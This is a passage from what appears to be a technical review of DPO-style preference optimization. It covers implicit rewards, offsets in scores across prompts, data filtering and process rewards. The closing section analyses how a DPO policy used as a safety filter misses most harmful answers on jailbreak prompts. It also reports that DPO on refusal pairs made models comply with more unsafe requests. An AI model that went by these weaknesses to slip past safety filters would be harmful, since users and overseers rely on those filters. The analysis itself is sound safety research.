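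Guo and colleagues worry that such additional signals may compromise the original purpose of alignment. Their alternative, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), starts by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to its average win rate minus 1/2. The second, a regularizer that doesn't depend on the preference labels, pulls the implicit rewards of pairs of responses together. Ordinary DPO computes the regularizer only between labelled responses, so their probabilities can fall together without penalty. Guo and colleagues show that extending the regularizer to all possible responses removes this freedom.

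Since nobody can list all possible responses, PRO treats the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which training already computes. One version for preference pairs uses DPO's loss and adds comparisons between each labelled response and the hyper response, all treated as ties.

These ties distinguish the two policies in the earlier likelihood displacement example, which had the same DPO loss. If both ties count as much as the real comparison, they add 1.76 to the loss of Policy A, which left the unseen response's probability unchanged, and 3.34 to the loss of Policy B, which moved most of its probability to that response.

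The ties also set the zero point of the scores. Both models give a labelled pair of responses hundreds of tokens long almost no probability, so the hyper response has a probability near 1 under both and scores almost exactly 0. If the policy could set every score separately and the three comparisons had equal weight, the chosen response would score 0.76 and the rejected one −0.76. The loss therefore has a finite optimum even with a single label, unlike DPO's. But these two scores are the same for every prompt, so they contain no information beyond which response won.

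Guo and colleagues found that PRO raised the probability of preferred responses with every type of feedback they tried. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with two versions of PRO, one for preference pairs and one for binary labels. These models had length-controlled win rates of 20.2% and 20.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO, 17.4% for KTO and 17.2% for NCA. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, they scored 29.0% and 30.1%, compared with 19.2% for DPO.

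They also deleted 99% of the desirable responses from Anthropic's preference data. With its original settings, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, and its policy produced repetitive, meaningless text. Increasing the weight of the regularizer sevenfold raised the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% that PRO reached with the full dataset. The regularizer clearly matters for training, but these experiments don't test how scores compare across prompts.

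### N-DPO and N-SimPO

Holding the total probability of a pair's two responses steady also prevents both from losing probability. *C2-DPO* (2025) constrains how much this total can change from the reference model to the policy. If the total stays the same while the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, the chosen response's probability must rise and the rejected one's must fall.

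Im and colleagues turn this idea into a penalty. They use each response's geometric mean token probability, written here as p for the policy and p_ref for the reference model, and add

`lambda × ( log( [ p(chosen) + p(rejected) ] / [ p_ref(chosen) + p_ref(rejected) ] ) )²`

to the loss. The constant lambda was between 0.025 and 0.1 in their final models. Added to a version of DPO that divides log-ratios by response length, the penalty gives N-DPO. Added to SimPO, it gives N-SimPO.

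The table covers three models trained on UltraFeedback. It shows each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, relative to the model before preference training.

| Model and measure | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, win rate | 23.66% | 25.48% | 26.34% | 26.05% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, benchmark change in points | −2.80 | −0.98 | −3.27 | −3.41 |
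| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, win rate | 21.72% | 24.97% | 26.74% | 25.54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, benchmark change in points | −3.25 | +3.04 | +1.14 | +3.69 |
| OLMo 7B, win rate | 8.96% | 9.88% | 5.15% | 8.70% |
| OLMo 7B, benchmark change in points | −1.58 | +0.72 | −0.73 | −4.81 |

N-DPO improved on DPO by both measures for all three models, while N-SimPO's results were mixed. The abstract reports a relative increase of more than 20% in AlpacaEval 2 scores, but Llama's score rose from 21.72% to 24.97%, a relative increase of 15%. N-DPO also had higher win rates than two methods that directly support the preferred response's probability. For Llama, DPO with added supervised training on preferred responses reached 4.12%, and DPOP, which penalizes a fall in their likelihood, reached 15.92%.

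N-DPO also divides by length, so only part of the gain comes from the penalty. In a separate comparison, Im and colleagues kept the length division and set lambda to 0. Adding the penalty back raised the win rate from 20.21% to 22.10% for Mistral, from 28.50% to 29.41% for Llama and from 7.34% to 8.02% for OLMo. These gains are consistent but small. The N-DPO scores in this comparison also differ from the main results by up to 4.4 points, which is more than the penalty's effect.

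The implicit rewards also ranked new pairs somewhat better, though not on every dataset. For Llama, accuracy rose from 74.7% with DPO to 77.2% with N-DPO on UltraFeedback and from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2, but fell from 59.6% to 58.7% on Anthropic's data. For OLMo, it rose by 0.3 to 2.1 points on all three datasets. The Mistral figures for N-DPO look misprinted, because one exactly matches an AlpacaEval score. N-SimPO changed accuracy by about a point or less for Mistral and Llama and raised it by up to 4.9 points for OLMo. All these tests compare answers to the same prompt.

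#### The tokens behind the fall

Im and colleagues also measured where in a response the log-probability falls. Of the roughly 55,000 tokens they examined for OLMo after DPO, 1.8% had a log-ratio below −2, with an average of −5.9. The average over all tokens was −0.16, so that 1.8% accounts for about 68% of the net fall. For Mistral, 4.9% of tokens account for about the same share. Many of these outliers carry little meaning, such as line breaks, full stops, "the" and the marker that ends a response.

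This helps explain how DPO can improve a policy's writing while lowering the probability of good responses.

For Llama, N-DPO moved the lowest token log-ratios toward zero, left the overall distribution much as it was, and kept the likelihood of chosen responses nearly steady. The other two models don't show such a clear improvement:

| Model and method | Average log-ratio, all tokens | Average log-ratio, outliers | Lowest log-ratio |
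|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | −0.30 | −4.09 | −22.6 |
| Mistral, N-DPO | −0.48 | −6.02 | −40.3 |
| OLMo, DPO | −0.16 | −5.90 | −57.4 |
| OLMo, N-DPO | −0.38 | −4.55 | −27.9 |

For Mistral, every measure got worse. For OLMo, the outliers became less extreme, but there were almost three times as many. The final N-DPO runs used about three times DPO's learning rate, which may partly explain this. If the sample includes rejected responses, some of the fall is also intended. With SimPO, the penalty reduced the average size of the outliers for both models.

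Im and colleagues explain the effect on outliers through the penalty's gradient. It divides the gradient of each token's probability by that probability, so they conclude that very unlikely tokens dominate. But in a softmax, the gradient of a token's probability contains the probability as a factor, which largely cancels the division. The push on a token's own raw score is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so an unlikely token gets a much stronger push than one with a probability of 0.99, but only about twice the push of one with a probability of 0.5.

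#### What the penalty conserves

Im and colleagues attribute likelihood displacement to a lack of normalization in the implicit reward. In their illustration, training lowers the "likelihoods" of two labelled responses but not of a third. The partition function then falls below 1, so dividing by it inflates the third response's probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning* (Im, Danieli and colleagues), a differently worded abstract of the same work, traces over-optimization in part to a mismatch between the partition functions of the learned and optimal models.

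Im and colleagues acknowledge that a language model never passes through the intermediate state in this illustration, because its softmax keeps the probabilities summing to 1. DPO's loss does not determine how much probability the labelled responses lose to other responses, but a penalty on the pair's total partly limits that loss.

The penalty doesn't estimate Z(x) either. Z(x) depends on the rewards of all possible responses, and the probabilities of two responses contain no information about those rewards. An optimal policy usually changes the total probability of a pair of responses, and a penalty on that total opposes the change. On the egg question, the optimal policy raises the combined probability of the two best answers from 70% to 90% and lowers that of the two worst from 80% to 53%.

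Dividing by length weakens the constraint further, since the sum of two geometric means isn't the probability of anything. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training lowers the chosen one's geometric mean from 0.50 to 0.49 and the rejected one's from 0.40 to 0.36. The chosen response is now 1.8% as likely as before, but with a lambda of 0.1 the penalty is 0.0003. N-DPO is therefore best seen as a mild regularizer that often improves training but still doesn't give its scores a zero that applies across prompts.

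### What each method fixes

The table compares these methods with DPO and with the losses that classify one response at a time. It shows the strongest claims each kind of score could support, assuming that training reaches the optimum and that the data cover the responses in question.

| Method | What it fixes | Labels it needs | Uses it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The gap between two responses | Preference pairs | Ranking, and gaps if labels are plentiful |
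| NCA | Scores relative to the other listed responses | Ratings or pairs | Ranking |
| KTO | Which side of a batch's reference point a response is on | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Coarse ranking |
| BCO | Scores relative to a moving average | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Ranking and gaps, and the other two after adding each prompt's log-odds of approval |
| DRO | The sum of the score and a learned V(x) | A numerical reward for each response | All four, if V(x) is kept and the rewards share a scale |
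| Reward partitioning | Probabilities among the logged responses | Several rewarded responses per prompt | Ranking and gaps |
| QRPO | One known offset for all prompts | A reward function and reference samples | All four, but only for standing among the reference model's answers |
| Cal-DPO | Fixed targets for chosen and rejected responses | Preference pairs | Ranking |
| PRO | Scores relative to all unlabelled responses | Pairs, thumbs or ratings | Ranking |
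| N-DPO | The pair's total length-normalized probability | Preference pairs | Ranking |

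## Using the policy as a reward model

When we use a policy's implicit reward to rank several answers to one prompt, the prompt offset cancels, so it can't cause ranking mistakes. The natural comparison is an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs. It can start from the same language model and use the same loss, so that the two differ only in how they compute the score.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

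Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. On the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model better in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was better in over 90%. The differences were modest, and the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

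Small differences can matter more when the labels feed back into training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2B. Ordinary DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two further rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 13.86% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.13% with labels from the implicit reward.

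Self-rewarding training uses a similar loop, but the policy labels its own answers when prompted to judge them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares these judgments with the same policy's implicit reward. Over three rounds with Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs. If their errors were independent, a disagreement rate of 50% would mean at least one of them was no better than guessing.

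The judge is the more likely source of the disagreement. An implicit reward usually reproduces the labels it was trained on, which here came from the previous round's judge. Yet the disagreement was almost as high on those pairs as on new ones, so the new judge's labels differed from the old judge's on about half of the training pairs. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement and ran DPO only on pairs where both methods agreed, which improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 14%.

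### Dependence on exact wording

An implicit reward generalizes worse than an explicit one built from the same model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace this difference to the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens.

An explicit reward model computes its score from its internal state at the end of the response, which reflects meaning as well as wording. A training step raises the score of any response whose internal state is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either. An implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of specific tokens. Making one token more likely at some position makes its alternatives, including synonyms, less likely.

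In the simplest case, each response is one token and training doesn't change the model's internal states. The chosen and rejected tokens follow the same prompt, so the softmax normalizer cancels in the DPO loss, and each update changes only those two tokens' raw scores. Tokens that never appear in the training data keep their original raw scores, so on any given prompt they all have the same implicit reward. Accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens therefore stays at 50% throughout training. An explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the internal states separate good responses from bad ones.

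Razin and colleagues then tested longer responses and let training change the whole model. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four hand-written chosen responses expressed agreement, and four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. Training had made the paraphrases that agreed less likely relative to those that disagreed.

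On ordinary preference data the effect is smaller, and explicit models don't always do better. The table shows average accuracy for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
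| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward lost almost all its accuracy when the mathematical solutions came from a different benchmark. But after training on chat, it was ten points better than the explicit model on mathematics and code. The token-based explanation predicts that explicit models will have no special advantage on a new subject, but not that they will do worse. In the last row, both have close to chance accuracy.

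The first row also conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found no difference on familiar data. Training settings may explain part of the conflict. For instance, Lin and colleagues trained their DPO policies for two passes through the data and their explicit models for one.

### Recognizing answers the policy cannot write

Implicit rewards may also be less accurate because the policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them, and for many problems writing a solution is much harder than checking one.

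Razin and colleagues show that this argument fails, because a policy can always score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ / beta). With a margin of 1 and a beta of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in 10^12 attempts, the policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer only about once in 45 million attempts.

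One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no fast method for finding one is known. The implicit reward from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy picked the valid route over an invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. When asked to write a route, the same policy never produced a valid one, even for the networks it had trained on.

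### Standing on newer benchmarks

The DPO models that Lambert and colleagues tested averaged 74.5% on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on its new version than on the original. The new version uses new human prompts instead of prompts from existing tests.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, includes an implicit reward from the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B.

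| Reward model | Type | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy when picking the best of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Explicit | 61.9% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |

An accuracy of 55.4% on pairs is only slightly better than guessing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score's form, because the models also had different training data and the Tülu policy was trained to write answers rather than grade them. Still, it suggests that someone choosing a reward model today should prefer a dedicated one, even for ranking answers to a single prompt.

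### A test for wrong offsets

None of these accuracies say anything about the prompt offset, since both responses in every pair answer the same prompt.

Detecting the offset requires responses to many prompts, with every response labelled good or bad by the same standard. Within-prompt accuracy is the share of good-bad pairs from the same prompt in which the good response scores higher. Cross-prompt accuracy is the same share for pairs from different prompts. With 500 prompts and two good and two bad responses to each, there are 2,000 within-prompt pairs and 998,000 cross-prompt pairs.

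Suppose good responses score 1 higher than bad ones on average, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each score. Within-prompt accuracy is then 92%, however much the offsets vary between prompts. Cross-prompt accuracy is 74% if the offsets have a standard deviation of 1, and 63% if they have a standard deviation of 2.

If easy prompts have more good responses, a score that only identified easy prompts would do well across prompts but be useless for comparing responses to the same prompt. Using equal numbers of good and bad responses to each prompt removes this advantage. A second run with the natural proportions then shows how the score would perform in practice.

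On pass/fail tasks, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the offset always lies between 0 and 1. An exactly optimal policy would therefore give every correct answer a positive score and every wrong answer a negative one, so its cross-prompt accuracy would be perfect even though the offsets vary. This makes pass/fail tasks a weaker test than ratings with several levels. But the margin can be tiny. At a beta of 0.1, a correct answer scores only 0.011 on a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time, while a wrong answer scores just below 0 on a problem it almost never solves. Small training errors would be enough to reverse the order of these two answers.

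### Published results across prompts

*WildReward* (2026) uses a version of this test on conversations between users and chatbots. It measures ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Both are drawn from the whole dataset, so nearly all the pairs are from different prompts. *WildReward* trains an explicit reward model to predict satisfaction levels inferred from users' replies, and finds that this model's scores are more consistent across prompts than those of conventional reward models.

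*Poolwise* studies the problem through data selection. Its main experiment pools four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and keeps the 30% with the highest reward scores. Six explicit reward models selected responses with average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. The responses selected by WildReward's model averaged 3.24, so its training for comparability gave it no clear advantage here.

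Most of the shortfall came from comparing responses to different prompts. Keeping each model's ranking within every prompt but choosing the best number of responses from each prompt would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. Also correcting the rankings within prompts would have added only about 0.04.

*Poolwise* also measures how much of the variation in scores is between prompts rather than within them. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, this share is 34% to 64% for the six models' scores but essentially zero for the human ratings. It is 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5 when they are prompted to give ratings. Much of the difference in average score between prompts is therefore unrelated to the quality that people rated.

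These results are for explicit reward models and judges. For implicit rewards, a figure from Razin and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much of the variation lies between prompts. They divided the average gap between the two responses in a pair by the standard deviation of all the scores in the test set. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the ratio was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit rewards. If scores are normally distributed, about 19% of the variation in explicit scores and about 48% of the variation in implicit rewards lay between prompts. The estimate can't separate offsets from real differences in quality or from the effect of response length. But it fits the theory, and the same check would be easy to run on individual scores.

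#### Labels that compare different prompts

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* does not provide direct evidence on this question, although it trains reward models on pairs of responses to different prompts. Its theoretical argument for such pairs is that their answers differ more on average, which makes the better one easier to identify.

However, the labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model rather than people. If that model learned from same-prompt pairs, the differences between its scores on different prompts are partly accidental, and the new models learned to copy those differences. The evaluation used each new model to pick the best of 500 answers to the same prompt, so it showed that cross-prompt labels can improve ranking within a prompt but did not test whether scores were comparable between prompts.

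*Reviving The Classics* (2025) states the assumption behind such labels, that every response has a reward on one scale and people compare responses by that reward. This is plausible for two wordings of the same question, but it is less clear that people would agree on whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

### Filtering training data

Developers often use reward models to choose training data. The effect of the prompt offset depends on whether they filter by the difference between two responses' scores or by a single response's score.

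Filtering preference pairs by reward gap cancels the offset. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses an already trained policy to compute the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, then trains another model on the pairs with the smallest gaps. With 10% of the data, this matched or beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. Keeping between 10% and 15% of the data worked best.

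The paper justifies the method by arguing that small gaps produce larger updates, since the DPO gradient contains the factor sigmoid(−gap). This factor is 0.5 at a gap of zero, falls toward zero as the gap grows, and rises toward 1 as the gap becomes more negative. A negative gap means that the policy prefers the response labelled as rejected, and the method puts these pairs first. Some are hard examples that the policy gets wrong and others are probably labelling errors, but the gap alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

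Filtering single responses by their scores doesn't cancel the offset. No result in *Poolwise* uses an implicit reward, but one of its experiments comes close to showing the effect of using one. It subtracts from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two instruction-tuned models. When beta is large, an optimal policy's implicit reward involves almost the same subtraction, because the offset is close to the reference model's average reward for that prompt.

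The subtraction made selection worse for all six reward models. Average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and 23% to 50% of the selected responses changed. The new selections contained fewer responses to prompts with good answers and more to prompts with poor answers. On IFEval, the share of selected responses that followed their instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

An implicit reward should have the same weakness when used as a filter, because it discards information about which prompts have good answers. With a small beta, the offset approaches the best available reward instead of the average, so the filter would favor the answers that were hardest for the reference model to produce, whatever their quality. The size of the effect on the final model is uncertain. In a preliminary test, *Poolwise* found no difference between models trained on data selected with and without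 the subtraction.

Training on absolute ratings can preserve the useful part of the scores' level. The squared error between scores and ratings for one prompt splits into two parts, one for differences between responses and one for their average. In *Poolwise*, 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained with both parts selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by models trained without the average. Their within-prompt pairwise accuracy was slightly lower (75.3% versus 76.1%), so a developer who chose by that measure would have picked the worse filter.

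### Rewards pooled in a batch

Reinforcement learning usually scores responses to many prompts together. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because

`average over the policy's responses of  constant × gradient of log pi(y|x)  =  constant × gradient of 1  =  0`

With a finite number of responses, however, the constant adds noise. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the average over a batch of different prompts doesn't remove the differences between prompts.

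Dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes the problem worse because the offsets inflate the divisor. If rewards vary within a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 and offsets vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled standard deviation is 2.06. Dividing by 2.06 gives the useful differences within a prompt a standard deviation of 0.24, whereas dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation would give 1. Most of the variation that remains comes from the offsets. Offsets can also change which behaviour training reinforces when a rule keeps only the best responses in a batch or clips rewards at a fixed value.

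### Transferring a teacher's log-ratio

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use an implicit reward from one model to train another. They take a small teacher before and after reinforcement learning and compute the log-ratio between the two versions. A larger student then trains to earn a high log-ratio on its own responses, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The optimal student is

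`student*(y|x)  ∝  student at start(y|x) × [ teacher after(y|x) / teacher before(y|x) ]^(1 / alpha)`

where alpha sets the strength of the penalty. Normalizing the student's probabilities cancels any prompt offset in the teacher's score.

Training a student on the teacher's log-ratio avoids copying the teacher's limitations. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics benchmark, the trained teacher scored 51.3%. Training a 7-billion-parameter student to imitate that teacher lowered the student's score from 56.7% to about 50%, while training it on the teacher's log-ratio raised the score to 63.1%. With the same teacher, Qwen3-4B improved from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%. The Qwen3-1.7B run took about four hours on eight A100 processors.

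The log-ratio has an unknown scale, even though the offset cancels. It equals the teacher's reward divided by the beta used to train the teacher, and Feng and colleagues point out that beta can't be recovered from the two checkpoints. They therefore adjust alpha during the student's training, raising it when the student's average token score is positive and lowering it when the score is negative.

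This rule relies on the zero point, and here zero has a useful meaning. Averaged over the student's own next-token probabilities, the score is

`KL( student || teacher before ) − KL( student || teacher after )`

so it is positive when the student is closer to the trained teacher than to the untrained one. (Feng and colleagues use only the student's most likely tokens, which makes this approximate.) The sign measures the student's position between two models, for which a log-ratio is well suited, and not the quality of its answers.

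### Scores for individual steps

Checking a long solution step by step helps locate errors, but collecting a label for every step is expensive. An implicit reward assigns a number to every token, so adding up the numbers in a step gives that step a score without step labels. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a DPO policy based on Pythia 2.8B. They edited a correct text to include a more senior job and a higher salary than the source supported. The scores changed noticeably for the tokens with the false details and stayed similar for the rest of the text.

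For an optimal policy whose reward arrives only at the end, the sum up to any point has a simple form:

`running total  =  soft value of the text so far  −  soft value of the prompt`

The soft value of an unfinished text is the prompt offset computed from the point where the text stops. The following solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and beta is 0.1. The pass rate at each point is how often the reference model would reach a correct answer if it continued from there.

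| Point in the solution | Pass rate | Soft value | Score of the step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 10% | 0.770 | | 0 |
| After a useful first step | 50% | 0.931 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| After an error in the second step | 0.1% | 0.314 | −0.617 | −0.456 |
| Wrong final answer | 0% | 0 | −0.314 | −0.770 |

The error gets by far the lowest score. The running total contains the soft value of the prompt, so it has the same offset problem as a complete score. A single step's score doesn't have this problem, because it is the difference between two soft values and the prompt's value cancels after the first step. But equal changes in pass rate don't get equal scores. An error that lowers the pass rate from 90% to 50% scores about −0.06, and one that lowers it from 10% to 0.1% scores about −0.46, so a fixed cutoff for bad steps would mostly find errors in hard problems.

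#### Process rewards from final answers

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trains log-ratio models to score steps. The simplest version labels only whether each final answer is correct and uses a cross-entropy loss, which here is the binary loss with its reference point at 0.

This loss trains only the total, but the normalization identity determines what the partial sums mean. For any opening of a response, the average of exp(total / beta) over the reference model's continuations is exactly exp(running total / beta). The running total is therefore a forecast of the final score, regardless of how well the policy was trained. It tends to be higher than the average final score of those continuations, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring ones.

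The paper's models outperformed earlier process reward models on the MATH dataset and took far fewer resources to develop. Those trained with cross-entropy did particularly well. Adding more responses to each problem helped more than adding problems. Further training on step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset brought no improvement. This suggests that the models had already learned most of what those labels could offer from the final answers, although the tests only measured how well the models selected complete solutions.

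PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, builds on this approach. During training, it keeps updating the log-ratio model based on whether the policy's latest answers are correct, so the step scores stay relevant as the policy changes.

#### When token scores mislead

Any log-ratio can be divided among tokens, but the parts are useful for training only if they track how each token affects the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues give an exact condition for this. At each point in the text, a token's score must equal the expected outcome of choosing it, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The multiplier and the constant can differ from point to point, but at any one point they must be the same for all candidate tokens. Ranking the tokens correctly isn't enough, because if three tokens have expected outcomes of 0, 1 and 2 but scores of 0, 1 and 4, training will favour the third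 token too strongly.

In competition mathematics, the hint-based score did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and adding such token scores to reinforcement learning reduced accuracy from 64.2% to between 24.2% and 33.9%. In biology, a related score did separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and training on it improved accuracy by about 27 points. Checking whether average token scores distinguish correct from incorrect responses takes much less compute than a failed training run.

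Token scores from DPO can also depend on when training stops. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared the sizes of token-level implicit rewards at successive checkpoints with their final sizes. The overall ranking of tokens became steadily more similar to the final one, but the top 20% of tokens overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. In a separate run that learned a weight for each token, 33.6% of the early top 20% were also in the final top 20%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

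## Using the policy as a safety filter

A policy trained to prefer safe answers could serve as a safety filter without further training. The filter would compute each response's implicit reward and block any response that scores below −t, where t is positive. It would apply the same threshold to every prompt, including untested ones. But the score's definition limits what the filter can catch, and better preference training doesn't remove those limits.

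### A policy that screens its own answers

A response scores below −t only if the reference model was more than exp(t / beta) times as likely as the policy to write it. A policy rarely writes such responses. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the ratio of the two probabilities is

`average of  pi_ref(y|x) / pi(y|x)  =  sum of  pi_ref(y|x)  ≤  1`

where the sum covers every response the policy can produce. This is the normalization identity with the two models swapped. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity that averages at most 1 can exceed a number c in at most 1/c of cases, so

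`share of the policy's responses that score below −t  ≤  exp( −t / beta )`

With a threshold of −0.5, the limit is 0.7% for a beta of 0.1 and 2 × 10^-22 for a beta of 0.01. The limit applies to each prompt separately and doesn't depend on how good the responses are.

The filter misses the largest share of harmful answers on the prompts where the policy gives them most often. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around safety training, makes the policy give harmful answers 90% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the filter can flag at most 0.7% of the answers, so it misses more than 99% of the harmful ones.

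If harmful answers are rare, say one in 1,000, the filter could flag all of them without exceeding the limit. But it flags an answer only if the reference model was at least 148 times as likely as the policy to give it, so it catches only answers that training had already made much rarer. Moving the threshold to −0.05 raises the limit to 61%, but the filter would then also block responses that training made only slightly less likely, many of them harmless.

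The calculation assumes that the responses come from the same distribution that the code scores, so sampling with a lower temperature or top-p changes the figures. It doesn't apply when the policy screens text from another source, because all of that text could score below the threshold. A filter that instead accepted only clearly positive scores would block nearly everything the reference model writes, including its good answers, because an answer can't score high if the reference model already gives it often.

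### The same harm at different scores

Suppose safe answers have a reward of 1, harmful answers have a reward of 0, beta is 0.1 and the policy is exactly optimal. The scores read off the policy then depend on how often the reference model gives safe answers.

| Safe answers from the reference model | Score of a safe answer | Score of a harmful answer | Harmful answers from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
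| 99% | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 0.069 | −0.931 | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.460 | −0.540 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.686 | −0.314 | 4% |
| One in a million | 0.998 | −0.002 | 98% |

A reward threshold of −0.5 catches harmful answers when the policy almost never gives them, but misses them when the policy gives them often. Harmful answers are most likely to be common on jailbreak prompts, or when preference training starts from a model tuned only to be helpful.

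The ranking within each prompt is perfect, since the safe answer always scores 1 above the harmful one. A threshold at exactly zero would also work here, as it does for any pass/fail reward with an exactly optimal policy. But a score of −0.002 comes from a log-ratio of −0.022 over the whole response, so numerical noise could change its sign. *Relax* found an average gap between training and inference software more than half that size for a single token. If the reward measures degrees of harm, a zero threshold fails even without this noise. A mildly harmful answer can score well above zero if the reference model usually gives worse ones, as the mediocre answer to the hard prompt did earlier.

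Measuring the harmful answer's reward relative to that of a refusal to the same prompt would cancel the offset and give the harmful answer −1 in every row. However, this depends on how training has changed the probability of the refusal.

### When training on refusals makes a model refuse less

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues trained two models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt taken from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and an explicit reward model broke ties. The researchers then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

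On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell similarly on the test prompts. The training objective did not reward helpfulness, so the drops did not come from the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness.

The cause was likelihood displacement. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was raising the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one. Both refusals lost probability, and some of it went to answers that complied. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full dataset.

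Such training reverses the scores a safety filter needs. Llama's share of responses that were not refusals rose from 25.6% to 66.6%, a factor of 2.6, while its share of refusals fell by more than half. If the change were the same on every prompt, then at a beta of 0.1 compliant answers as a group would score about 0.10 and refusals about −0.08. Using a refusal as the anchor would widen the error, because compliant answers would then score 0.18 above the anchor. The DPO loss fell throughout, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have seen nothing wrong.

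Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs cause the trouble. Their measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, adds up the model's internal state vectors over each response and compares the totals:

`CHES  =  chosen total · rejected total  −  ‖ chosen total ‖²`

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Among subsets of the UltraFeedback dataset, those with higher scores always had a larger fall in the log-probability of preferred responses. Neither the number of edits between the two texts nor the similarity of their final internal states predicted the fall. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding ordinary supervised training to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

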